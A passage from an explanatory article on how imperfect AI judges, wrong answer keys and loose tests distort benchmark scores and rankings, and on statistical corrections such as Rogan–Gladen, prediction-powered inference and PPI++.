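Changing the judge while keeping the answers fixed is a more direct test of whether the judge matters. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, had five models solve 4,181 olympiad-level mathematics problems. They graded the answers with Omni-Judge, which came with the original benchmark, and again with GPT-5 mini. Both judges compared each answer with a stored one. The table shows how many points higher or lower each model scored with Omni-Judge than with GPT-5 mini:

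| Model | Easiest problems | Hardest problems |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −2.5 | −6.7 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | −3.1 | −9.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −3.3 | −12.0 |
| GPT-5 | −2.3 | +2.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | −1.5 | +3.9 |

The gap between Gemini and Kimi changes by almost 16 points depending on the judge on the hardest problems, but by less than two on the easiest. Over the whole benchmark, Gemini moves into first place when GPT-5 mini grades. This is evidence against simple favouritism, since the switch mostly helped GPT-5's rivals even though GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 share a developer. Favouritism may have less effect when the judge has a reference answer than when it chooses which response is better.

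To find out which judge was at fault, two mathematicians examined 100 of the 338 GPT-5 answers on which the judges disagreed. In 14 cases the question or the stored answer was faulty. Among the rest, Omni-Judge was wrong 96.4% of the time, usually because it failed to recognise that two expressions were equivalent. The judges disagreed on 8% of GPT-5's answers, but their totals were nearly equal because the disagreements went in both directions and cancelled out. The mathematicians did not check any other model's answers, and because they looked only at disagreements, they could not find answers that both judges had graded wrongly in the same way.

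### Error bars that leave out the judge

The confidence interval around a score usually reflects only the sample of questions, or only repeated runs. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, treats the judge and the wording of its instructions as further sources of variation and calls the whole "total evaluation error". In simplified form, with N questions, V wordings and M judges:

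variance of the score = question variance / N + wording variance / V + judge variance / M + interactions

With one wording and one judge, V and M are both 1, and adding questions does not reduce the variance terms for wording and judge. The usual confidence interval leaves those terms out, so it keeps narrowing as questions are added.

Messing measured the variance components on AILuminate, a safety benchmark, using 141 responses from four models and a panel of three judges. Differences between judges, including disagreements over particular responses and differences in how wording affected their scores, made up 73% of the variance. Wording by itself contributed less than 0.5%. In this application and one on political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small, so corrected intervals would be about two to three times as wide.

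A second test used 4,676 contests from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. Messing had three judges score every contest under five wordings, then checked how often an interval based on one judge and one wording contained the average over all fifteen combinations. A 95% interval should contain it 95% of the time, but with 2,000 contests it did so only 78% of the time, and that share fell as contests were added.

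Developers can also exploit unmodelled variation by submitting many versions of a model and publishing only the best score. With a single judge and wording, doing this with 27 versions raises the score by an expected 56 points on Chatbot Arena's Elo scale (the kind used to rate chess players). Averaging over three judges and five wordings reduces the expected gain to 32 points.

Benchmarks with automatic tests have related problems. The published intervals for Terminal-Bench 2.0 reflect only the variation between reruns of the same 89 tasks, and they don't overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing also accounted for the choice of tasks and the software that runs the agent, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

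All of this concerns reliability, meaning whether another judge or wording would have given the same result. Averaging over judges reduces the effect of their individual quirks but not of any error they share, and Messing's wider intervals don't account for shared error either. On the Arena contests, averaging did raise agreement with individual human votes from 67.0% to 72.5%, so at least some of the quirks were mistakes.

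### Wrong answer keys

An answer key that contains errors has a sensitivity and a specificity, even though it grades every model in the same way. Suppose a share w of the stored answers are wrong, and a model is as accurate on those questions as on the rest. A correct answer fails whenever the stored answer is wrong, so sensitivity is 1 − w. An incorrect answer passes only if it matches a wrong stored answer. This hardly ever happens on an open-ended mathematics problem, so specificity is close to 1 and the score is about (1 − w) × θ. When a question has only two options, an incorrect answer always matches a wrong stored answer, so specificity is also 1 − w and J is 1 − 2w.

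FrontierMath is an open-ended benchmark of very hard mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI. A second version was released in June 2026, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected and 12 removed problems, which together make up 42% of the original 350. An earlier article, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, had put the share of faulty problems on release at 7%, and Epoch AI then knew of uncorrected errors in only 2%. The errors people have noticed can evidently be a small fraction of the total. Digital Applied (2026) relays Epoch AI's finding that scores rose for all models and rankings stayed similar. This is the expected pattern when wrong answer keys mostly cause correct answers to be marked wrong, at similar rates for every model.

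Audits of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions in many subjects, have produced different estimates of how many errors it contains. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* reports that FutureHouse, a company that builds research agents, found published evidence against 29% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions. The same post reports that Scale AI, one of the benchmark's makers, then found 18% in its own check.

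*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest audit. Its experts accepted 641 questions unchanged, revised 1,170 and could not settle 689. A revision could concern the question, the answer or the worked solution, so not all 1,170 had wrong answers. Seven models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the revised benchmark, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions where the problem or the answer had been faulty. Part of that rise could be an artefact, because the reviewers used models' answers to spot suspicious questions and to check revisions. This makes revisions that raise the models' scores more likely than revisions that lower them.

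Errors in an answer key can reward a model for wrong answers. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) examines a benchmark in which models sort scanned documents into categories, and finds that about 10.5% of the labels are wrong. If the test set has the same error rate, a model that always named the true category would score 89.5%, below the leading score of 98.8%. To reach 98.8%, a model would have to match wrong labels on at least 9.3% of the documents, so its true accuracy could be at most 90.7%. The audit also found that a classifier could match 69% of the labels using only an identification code stamped on most of the documents.

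Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for wrong labels using only the pattern of models' answers. Stronger models normally match the answer key more often, so a question where they match it less often probably has a wrong key. Using the answers of 114 models, they fitted both the normal pattern and its reverse to every question in seven benchmarks, and flagged the questions that the reverse fitted better. About 81% of the flagged questions had a wrong or debatable label, against 3% of the others. Those rates imply that about 6% or 7% of all the questions they analysed have such a label. A language model judged the labels, drawing on the judgments of several others, so these percentages also contain grader errors.

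Most models agreed with the wrong labels at similar rates. The exception was Skywork-Reward V2, a reward model (a model that scores answers, mainly for training other models), which matched 78% of the wrong labels on the preference benchmarks, compared with 38% for its peers. On a benchmark where 5% of the labels are wrong, that 40-point difference adds two points to its score relative to theirs. Land and Bikel suggest that the model may have trained on overlapping data, or that its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmark, but we can't tell which from its answers alone.

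### Tests that are too loose or too strict

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) strengthened the tests in SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of Python bugs. They had language models write tests for lines of code that the existing tests never reached, then write plausible but incorrect fixes that passed the tests, and further tests to catch those fixes. The new suites rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 fixes that had passed before. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

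Earlier checks had found fewer incorrect fixes. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) summarises two of them. One found that 7.8% of the fixes that passed were incorrect, and the other found that 12.75% of the fixes it examined were incorrect. *UTBoost* (2025) also wrote extra tests and identified 345 incorrect fixes that had passed across two versions of the benchmark. Different agents and methods explain some of the spread, but a stricter definition of "correct" may explain some of it too. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, 25 fixes fail a new test because they do not convert a numeric password to text, but the paper's summary of the issue does not mention numeric passwords.

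OpenAI regards unstated requirements like these as a flaw. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, each reviewed by at least six engineers. The tests or the description had serious faults in 59.4% of the audited problems. Some tests required a function name that the description never gave, and others checked for features that it left out. The audit sampled problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not reliably solve, so 59.4% is not the rate for the whole benchmark. But the faulty problems found in the audit alone make up about 16% of the benchmark.

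SWE-bench Verified thus has low specificity on some problems and low sensitivity on others. The resulting errors partly offset each other in the total score, but not necessarily equally for each model. OpenAI found that the leading models could reproduce details of some of the original fixes from memory. A model that remembers the required function name passes a test that an equally correct solution with a different name fails, so the benchmark's sensitivity is higher for that model. In the identity, memorisation adds to a model's signed error.

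OpenAI first recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, then audited that benchmark too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a review assisted by AI agents judged 27.4% of the benchmark's 731 tasks broken, while a review by software engineers judged 34.1% broken. The reviews differed most on tests that check too little, which the engineers chose as the main fault in 9.4% of tasks and the agents in 4.1%. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. By then, the best model had scored 80.3%. If the engineers are right, only 65.9% of tasks are sound, so that model must have passed broken tasks making up at least 14% of the benchmark, whether through loose tests, lucky guesses or memorised solutions.

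### When the ranking changes

A ranking reverses only when the difference in signed error is larger than the true gap and in the opposite direction. This happened at the top of SWE-bench Verified. Before Yu and colleagues added their tests, the leading agent was 1.4 points ahead of the second. It then lost 16.6 points, while the second lost 12.0. That 4.6-point difference put the second agent in first place, 3.2 points ahead of the former leader. The much smaller corrections in *UTBoost* still changed 24% of the rankings on SWE-bench Verified and 41% on a smaller version of the benchmark. The top two agents on SWE-bench Verified went from 55.0% and 54.2% to a tie at 53.6%.

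The ranking of models is more stable when their scores are further apart or when grading errors affect them more evenly. *KnowVis* (2026) tests whether image generators get facts about the world right, and its evaluators corrected the judge's mistakes by hand for five models. The corrections swapped only one pair of adjacent models in the ranking. This is weak evidence about judges in general, because the audit was partial and covered so few models.

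Some changes of rank after an audit may be unrelated to the errors. Audits often remove questions as well as repair them, and the order of models with close scores can depend on which questions remain. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, rescored models on random halves of five benchmarks, keeping the mix of topics and difficulty the same. Depending on the benchmark, 11% to 35% of pairs of models from different families that had been within one point of each other typically swapped places, although no answers or labels changed.

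## Correcting a score with a sample of trusted labels

An evaluator who knows a grader's sensitivity and specificity can work back from the raw score to the true accuracy by inverting the raw-score formula:

p = (1 − q0) + J × θ

Subtracting 1 − q0 and dividing by J gives

θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and it is now called the Rogan–Gladen estimator. For the judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, it corrects a raw score of 66% to 0.36 / 0.60 = 60%, which is the true score.

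If J is zero, the formula fails, because every model then gets the same score on average. The formula can also give impossible answers, such as correcting a raw score of 27% from this judge to −5%, because even a model that is always wrong scores 30% on average. Chance could explain this if the model is very weak, but so could a wrong estimate of the judge's specificity.

### What the correction costs in precision

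In practice, the evaluator has to estimate the error rates from a calibration set. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected score:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ² × q1(1 − q1)/m1] / J²

Here n is the number of test answers, and m0 and m1 are the numbers of incorrect and correct answers in the calibration set. The first term comes from the random choice of test questions. The second comes from error in the estimated specificity, which matters most when many answers are incorrect. The third comes from error in the estimated sensitivity, which matters most when many answers are correct.

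All three terms are divided by J² because the correction divides by J. An error of one point in the raw score becomes 1.7 points when J is 0.6 and 5 points when J is 0.2. If J is halved, the evaluator therefore needs at least four times as much data for the same precision.

Suppose the judge marks 1,000 test answers, and experts label a separate random sample of 200 answers from the same model, finding 120 correct and 80 incorrect. The corrected score is 60%, with a 95% margin of error of 9.9 points. Three quarters of the variance comes from the expert-labelled sample, so even an unlimited number of test answers would reduce the margin only to 8.6 points. The raw score has a margin of only 2.9 points, but it is centred on the wrong value.

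The correction replaces bias with noise, which can make the total error larger. In this example, the raw score is typically off by 6.2 points and the corrected score by 5.0. With 100 calibration labels instead of 200, the corrected score would typically be off by 6.7 points, so the raw score would be more accurate. Fiedler credits Greiner with showing in 2003 that the corrected estimate can have the larger error.

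Lee and colleagues build their confidence interval from the variance formula, after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts behind each error rate. This adjustment makes the interval more reliable in small samples. They tested it with the same judge at 21 levels of true accuracy. Each test used 1,000 test answers and 200 calibration labels, and they repeated it 10,000 times. The interval contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time at every level. The usual interval around the raw score almost never contained it, except near the crossover at 75%.

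They also show how to divide a fixed number of calibration labels between incorrect and correct answers:

m0 / m1 ≈ (1/p − 1) × √((1 − q0) / (1 − q1))

At a raw score of 66%, the ideal ratio of labels on incorrect answers to labels on correct ones is 0.9, so an even split is nearly ideal. At a raw score of 42%, which means a true accuracy of 20%, the ratio is 2.4, so 141 of 200 labels should go to incorrect answers. If the test set is very large, this reduces the margin of error from 12.1 points with an even split to 10.4. Since the error rates are unknown at the start, Lee and colleagues suggest estimating them from a pilot sample of about ten correct and ten incorrect answers.

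This rule is hard to follow because nobody knows which answers are incorrect until an expert has checked them. The evaluator could send experts more of the answers that the judge failed, but that sample would contain too few of the incorrect answers that the judge passed. The estimated specificity would then be too high unless the evaluator adjusted for how the answers were chosen.

Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labels produce an interval less than 10 points wide. It uses the same judge, an unlimited test set and a raw score of 30%. That score corresponds to a true accuracy of zero, and the interval cannot go below zero, so its lower half is cut off. Even then, their formula gives a width of about 13 points with 100 labels of each kind, and getting below 10 points takes about 180 of each kind. At a raw score of 66%, where neither end is cut off, getting below 10 points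 takes more than 500 labels in total.

At that point, the evaluator might do better without the judge. If experts label 200 randomly chosen answers and the evaluator reports the share that are correct, the margin of error is 6.8 points, compared with 9.9 for the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Lee and colleagues calculate that, with equal sensitivity and specificity and an unlimited test set, the estimator can beat human labels alone only if both rates are above about 85%. At 90%, it does so when the true accuracy is between 17% and 83%.

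None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena votes was good enough to beat human labels alone, although stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was good enough.

### Adding the average error instead

The Rogan–Gladen estimator uses the experts' labels only to estimate the judge's error rates. It doesn't use the fact that 120 of the 200 sampled answers (60%) were correct, which is direct evidence about the true accuracy if the sample is random.

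Prediction-powered inference uses this evidence. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe it as a general method for combining many cheap predictions with a few trusted measurements. For an accuracy score, it has three steps:

1. The judge marks the test answers, and the evaluator calculates the share that pass (66%).
2. The judge marks the calibration answers too, and the evaluator subtracts its pass rate from the share that experts found correct. The judge passes 132 of the 200 answers and 120 are correct, so the difference is −6 points.
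3. The evaluator adds this difference to the test score, which gives 60%.

As a formula,

estimate = pass rate in test set + average of (true label − judge's mark) in calibration set

This doesn't require the judge's sensitivity or specificity, and the same idea works for medians, regression coefficients and predictions that are numbers. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that the version for averages is what survey statisticians call the difference estimator. Its variance is

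variance = p(1 − p)/n + variance of (judge's mark − true label)/m

where m is the size of the calibration set. Nothing is divided by J, so a poor judge does less damage. In the example, the margin of error is 6.5 points.

That is barely better than the 6.8 points from human labels alone, and with a worse judge it would be larger. Angelopoulos (2023), in *PPI++*, addresses this by adding a weight, λ, that controls how much the estimate depends on the judge:

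estimate = share correct in calibration set + λ × (pass rate in test set − pass rate in calibration set)

When λ is 0, the estimate uses the human labels alone, and when λ is 1, it is ordinary prediction-powered inference. Suppose the judge passes 70% of the calibration answers but only 66% of the test answers. The calibration sample probably happens to contain too many good answers, so the evaluator should lower the estimate. But the judge makes mistakes, so part of the 4-point gap may be noise. λ determines how much of the gap to subtract.

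With a very large test set, the best λ is PPV + NPV − 1, the same factor by which a misclassified exposure shrinks a difference in risk. It is 0.64 here, because 82% of the answers that the judge passes are correct, compared with 18% of those it fails. With a test set only five times the size of the calibration set, the best λ is 0.53. The results for the example are:

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin of error |
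|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 66% | 2.9 points |
| Human labels alone | 60% | 6.8 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 60% | 9.9 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 60% | 6.5 points |
| PPI++ | 60% | 5.6 points |

The evaluator also has to estimate λ, and a small calibration set makes that estimate unreliable. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, deals with this by pulling the estimate towards a more stable value. Arawjo's software does not report any statistics when there are fewer than 15 human labels.

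The predictions must also be independent of the data used for the estimate, as *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses. An evaluator can easily break this requirement by rewriting the judge's instructions until the judge agrees with the calibration labels. The judge will then look more accurate on those answers than it is on the test set, and the correction will be too small. Arawjo notes that evaluation systems rarely keep the labels for improving a judge separate from the labels for checking it.

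### How the methods compare on real votes

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the order in the table holds generally. With large samples and an imperfect judge that is better than chance, prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen, and PPI++ with the best λ does at least as well as either.

They also derive the most precise estimator possible when experts label a random sample. It replaces each of the judge's marks with the share of correct answers among the calibration answers that got that mark. In the running example, a pass counts as 0.82 of a correct answer and a fail as 0.18. For yes-or-no labels, this is equivalent in large samples to PPI++ and to maximum likelihood, which chooses the accuracy, sensitivity and specificity that make all the observed marks and labels most probable.

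In simulations where experts labelled 1% to 10% of 2,000 answers, PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than those from ordinary prediction-powered inference. When sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, so J was only 0.2, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++.

Chen and colleagues then used real votes from Chatbot Arena, where people had compared Claude Opus 4 with three other models. Each comparison had 414 to 494 votes. Two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, voted on the same pairs of answers. Chen and colleagues treated a random 10% of the human votes as the calibration set, hid the rest, and calculated 90% intervals for the win rate in the full set of human votes. They repeated this 1,000 times.

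| Method | Average width of interval | How often it contained the true win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | not compared | from 0% to nearly 100% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 76–96 points | 100% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 35–44 points | slightly more than 90% |
| PPI++, efficient estimator, maximum likelihood | 27–30 points | close to 90% |

An interval 76 points wide is nearly useless, since a win rate can only be between 0% and 100%. The judges were weak, with an estimated J between 0.14 and 0.46, and dividing by J does the most harm when judges are weak.

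However, even the best methods don't seem to have gained anything from these judges. Each calibration set contained only 41 to 49 human votes. By the standard formula, those votes alone would give an interval about 24 to 26 points wide, slightly narrower than the 27 to 30 points from PPI++. In large samples, PPI++ with the best λ cannot do worse than human labels alone, but this guarantee does not cover a λ estimated from so few votes.

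A judge's score can provide more information than a yes-or-no mark. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) compares the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which requires splitting the scores into two categories, with a method that estimates how true quality changes along the whole scale. With a J of about 0.44, the second method needed substantially fewer labels. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues where the relationship between true quality and the judge's rating was nonlinear, fitting the curve also gave narrower intervals than PPI++, which multiplies every rating by the same λ.

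### Choosing which answers the experts see

So far, the calibration set has been a simple random sample. An evaluator may have good reason to sample differently, for instance if the judge is reliable on arithmetic but not on long proofs. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, shows that a study can be more efficient if it collects more human ratings for the kinds of answers where the judge's ratings predict human ratings poorly.

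Design-based supervised learning uses a sample of trusted labels to remove the bias that a model's labelling errors would cause in later analysis. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) developed it in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* for social scientists who label documents with language models and then analyse the labels. For example, a researcher might have a model mark social media posts as hate speech and then study which kinds of users write it. In one of the paper's simulations, uncorrected labels that were 90% accurate led to 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time.

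Applied to AI answers, the method works as follows:

1. The evaluator decides the probability, π, that each answer goes to an expert. It can depend on the judge's mark, the subject or anything else that is known about every answer, but it must never be zero.
2. The evaluator splits the answers into several groups. For each group, a statistical model learns from the expert labels in the other groups to predict whether an answer is correct. This keeps an answer's own label from influencing its prediction.
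3. Each answer gets a corrected label. If no expert saw it, this is just the prediction. If an expert did, it is prediction + (expert's label − prediction) / π.
4. The evaluator averages the corrected labels or uses them as the outcome in a regression.

Suppose experts see one answer in five, and the prediction for an answer is 0.82. If an expert marks the answer correct, its corrected label is 0.82 + 0.18/0.2 = 1.72. If the expert marks it incorrect, the label is 0.82 − 0.82/0.2 = −3.28. Neither number makes sense for a single answer, but the average over all the answers is right because each labelled answer also represents four similar ones that no expert saw, so its prediction error counts five times.

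If the evaluator sends half of the proofs to experts but only a twentieth of the arithmetic answers, each judge error found in the sample counts twice for proofs and 20 times for arithmetic. The estimate is valid even if the judge is badly biased, because it relies on known sampling probabilities rather than assumptions about the judge's mistakes. A better judge only makes the estimate more precise. The main risk is a very small sampling probability π, because a single expert label that differs sharply from the judge's score can then change the estimate substantially.

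In tests on 18 datasets, Egami and colleagues found that the method had little bias and that its intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. Its typical error was similar to that of methods without such a guarantee. To compare AI models, the evaluator can regress the corrected labels on which model wrote each answer, provided the experts see answers from every model.

### When the calibration answers come from a different test

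Egami and colleagues explicitly exclude cases where the documents of interest are not available when the experts do their labelling. Such cases are common in AI evaluation, where experts may label answers to one test and the evaluator may want to use those labels months later to correct a score on another.

Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80% on the test that supplied the calibration answers and 60% on a new, harder test. The judge's sensitivity and specificity are 0.9 and 0.7 on both tests. The judge passes 78% of the calibration answers, which is 2 points too low, so prediction-powered inference adds 2 points to the new test's raw score of 66% and gives 68%. But that raw score was already 6 points too high, so the correction goes in the wrong direction. The Rogan–Gladen estimator gives the correct 60%, because sensitivity and specificity have not changed.

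Lee and colleagues set out what has to stay the same for each method to work. For this example, with large samples and the λ that would be best for the calibration answers, the results are:

| Method | What must be the same in both sets | Estimate (true value 60%) |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | the share of correct answers | 80% |
| PPI++ | how likely an answer is to be correct, given its mark | 73% |
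| Prediction-powered inference | the average gap between mark and truth | 68% |
| Raw score | nothing, as it uses no calibration set | 66% |
| Rogan–Gladen | sensitivity and specificity | 60% |

PPI++ was the most precise method when the calibration answers were a random sample of the same population, but here it is further off than ordinary prediction-powered inference. Its precision comes from using the share of correct answers in the calibration set as evidence about the test set, and here that share is misleading. The Rogan–Gladen estimator ignores the share, so it is right here, although it was noisy when the calibration answers were a random sample.

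Lee and colleagues confirmed this in simulations where the test accuracy stayed at 50% and the calibration accuracy varied from 25% to 75%. Only the Rogan–Gladen estimator remained unbiased throughout. Chen and colleagues, who recommend PPI++ and the efficient estimator for their precision, leave this kind of change to future work.

Which recommendation applies therefore depends on where the labels come from. If experts can label a random sample of the answers being scored, PPI++ is the better choice. If the labels come from a different set of answers, Rogan–Gladen is safer, but only if the judge's error rates are the same on both sets. They may not be if the new test is harder, because it may produce subtler mistakes, which the judge would miss more often.

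### How many human labels a judge can save

The value of a judge depends on ρ, the correlation between its marks and the true labels. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that no unbiased method can make a random sample of human labels worth more than

1 / (1 − ρ²)

times as many labels, however many answers the judge marks. The evaluator needs at least 1 − ρ² times as many labels as without the judge, so the largest share that the judge can save is ρ². PPI++ reaches this limit when the test set is very large. In the running example, ρ² is 0.385, so 200 human labels can be worth at most 325. With 1,000 test answers, they are worth 294.

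Dorner and colleagues also prove that if the judge's verdicts are correct at least half the time, but no more often than the answers of the model it judges, ρ² cannot exceed 0.5. The judge can then reduce the number of human labels needed by at most half.

Suppose, for example, that a model gets 950 of 1,000 answers right and the judge also marks 950 correctly, so each makes 50 mistakes. The judge would be most useful if it failed all 50 incorrect answers and 50 correct ones. Every incorrect answer would then be among the 100 that the judge failed, but only half of those 100 would be incorrect, and ρ² would be 0.47. If the judge instead missed 25 incorrect answers and failed 25 correct ones, ρ² would be 0.22. If it passed everything, ρ² would be zero and the judge would save no trusted labels.

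The limit becomes looser as the judge improves relative to the model. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, a set of human labels can be equivalent to one up to four times as large, instead of twice as large. The limit can also be much tighter. Suppose the questions have two possible answers, an older model acts as the judge, and the new model correctly answers every question the older one does, plus some others. The judge can then save at most one label in nine, because it is wrong whenever the two models disagree.

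Dorner and colleagues also measured ρ on real benchmarks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, they replaced the answer key with the judge's answers. The possible saving in trusted labels was less than half in every case except when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 stood in for expert raters, the saving was always less than half, though sometimes close to it. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no marks increased the savings, but they stayed below half when the judge was weaker than the model it judged.

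These judges are now old, but better judges do not remove the limit, because it depends on how the judge compares with the model being evaluated. The most important assumption is that judging is about as hard as answering. Dorner and colleagues accept that larger savings in trusted labels are possible when judging is much easier, or when there is enough data to train a specialised grader. For instance, a judge with a reliable answer key can grade far more accurately than it could solve the problems itself.

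The proof also assumes that experts label a random sample. Choosing the sample more cleverly could help, because a judge that is weaker overall may be stronger in some subjects. But when Dorner and colleagues treated the 57 subjects of MMLU separately, using GPT-4 to judge two stronger models could not save more than half of the labels in any subject. Even using the stronger Claude model to judge GPT-4 could save that many in only six subjects.

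Later work has mostly refined the limit rather than overturned it. Arawjo proposes a rule of thumb based on simulations: a judge is worth using if ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. By the formula, each human label is worth at most 1.67 labels when ρ² is 0.4 and 1.25 when it is 0.2. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) constrains a maximum-likelihood estimate with bounds on how bad the judge can be. The proof doesn't cover this kind of information, because it assumes nothing about the judge beyond what the sample shows, so the method could in principle save more labels than the formula allows if the bounds are right.

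The judge's scores also cost money, so the saving in money is smaller than the saving in labels. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, a trusted label costs about 16 times as much as a judge's score. At that ratio, and with a ρ² of 0.385, the best mixture of trusted labels and judge's scores would reduce the total cost of reaching a given precision by only about 12%. If an expert's label costs thousands of times as much as a judge's score, the saving approaches the full 38.5%.

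Someone who plans to use the judge anyway still needs the correction, even if the savings are small. Arawjo found that statistical tests on raw judge scores produce too many false positives, and that for many measures of agreement between judges and people, the risk is highest when agreement is "almost perfect". In one demonstration, using a judge in "substantial agreement" with human raters would have led a researcher to publish a difference that did not exist.

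Using the same labels for several models could reduce the number of labels needed the most, and the limit doesn't rule this out because it applies to one model at a time. Fiedler points out that Rogan–Gladen allows this in principle, since sensitivity and specificity could be properties of the judge alone, whereas PPI++ generally needs labelled answers from each model. If 200 labels are shared across ten models, that averages 20 labels per model. Dorner and colleagues do not allow for this reduction because, without further assumptions, a judge's bias can vary widely between models. The reduction therefore depends on the judge making the same kinds of mistakes, at the same rates, on all ten models.

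## When a correction is worse than none

The Rogan–Gladen estimator requires the error rates for the answers it corrects. If an evaluator takes them from another model's answers, or an epidemiologist from another population, the correction subtracts the wrong amount, and dividing by J magnifies the mistake.

The raw score depends on the grader's actual rates, while the correction uses the calibrated ones. Putting the raw-score formula into the estimator shows what remains:

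error in corrected score = [θ × (change in q1) − (1 − θ) × (change in q0)] / J

A change here is the model's actual rate minus the calibrated rate, and J is calculated from the calibrated rates. The numerator is the difference between the grader's actual signed error on this model and the signed error expected from the calibrated rates.

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.6 on the calibration answers, so J is 0.3. The evaluator uses these rates to correct the score of a model with a true accuracy of 60%, but the judge's specificity on this model's answers is 0.5. The raw score is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 62%, which is 2 points too high, and the corrected score is (0.62 + 0.6 − 1) / 0.3 = 73%. The judge passes 4 percentage points more of the answers than the calibration rates predict, and dividing by 0.3 turns this into an error of 13 points.

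A reader can't tell from the confidence interval that the corrected estimate is wrong. With 1,000 test answers and a very large calibration set, the interval runs from 63% to 83% and excludes the true value. Crayton's corrected effect had an interval so wide that the estimate was useless, but nobody could mistake it for a precise result.

Whether the correction does harm also depends on how wrong the raw score was. At a true accuracy of 60%, the raw score needs little correction, because 60% is close to this judge's crossover point of 57%, where the two kinds of mistake cancel. The corrected score is then closer to the truth than the raw score only if the actual specificity is between about 0.59 and 0.62. For a model with a true accuracy of 20%, the same drop in specificity gives a raw score of 54% and a corrected score of 47%, so the correction helps, although both scores are far too high.

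In a comparison of two models, shared calibration subtracts the same amount from both scores and divides both results by J. The corrected gap is therefore the raw gap divided by J, and the same model stays ahead. If unequal error rates have put the wrong model first, the correction widens its lead.

Suppose J is 0.3 and unequal error rates add 4 points to the better model's raw lead. If its true lead is 40 points, the raw lead is 16 and the corrected lead is 53, so the correction brings the estimate closer to the truth. If its true lead is 2 points, the raw lead is 4.6 and the corrected lead is 15.3, so the correction makes the estimate worse. Shared calibration is therefore most dangerous when models are close, which is when people most want a precise comparison.

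### The wrong assumption about equal error rates

Epidemiologists often correct an odds ratio with published error rates, which rarely distinguish between people with and without the disease. In *Potential sensitivity of bias analysis results to incorrect assumptions*, Johnson, Flanders and colleagues (2014) simulated what happens when the correction makes a wrong assumption about how error rates differ between these two groups. In one set of simulations, 10% of 10,000 people had a disease, 10% were exposed, and the true odds ratio was 1. Sensitivity and specificity were about 0.90 for people without the disease. For people with the disease (the cases), both were either the same as for people without it, five percentage points higher, or five points lower. The table shows the median odds ratio after each correction.

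| Cases' actual records | Uncorrected | Assuming equal accuracy | Assuming cases more accurate | Assuming cases less accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally accurate | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.54 | 0.43 |
| More accurate | 0.75 | 0.56 | 1.01 | 0.18 |
| Less accurate | 1.42 | 1.95 | 2.46 | 1.01 |

A correction removes the bias if its assumption about the errors is right, but each wrong assumption gives a worse answer than no correction. This is true even of the usual assumption of equal accuracy. When it is false, the correction enlarges the difference that the unequal errors created.

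In the setting that gave the 0.18, 56% of the calculations produced a negative odds ratio, which is impossible, and Johnson and colleagues left those results out of the median. This many impossible values show that the assumed rates do not fit the data, but there was no such warning for the 2.46.

These corrections used probabilistic bias analysis to allow for uncertainty about the rates. Each one drew sensitivity and specificity 10,000 times from a range of five points on either side of the most likely value. But if the assumed pattern of rates is wrong, the resulting interval is centred on the wrong answer. When cases had more accurate records and the correction assumed identical rates, the 95% interval was 0.19 to 0.69, although the true odds ratio was 1.

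Chance can cause a similar problem. In another simulated dataset, everyone had the same probability of being misclassified, but the realised rates happened to differ slightly between the groups. The uncorrected odds ratio was 1.14, and correcting it with the same rates for each group raised it to 1.30.

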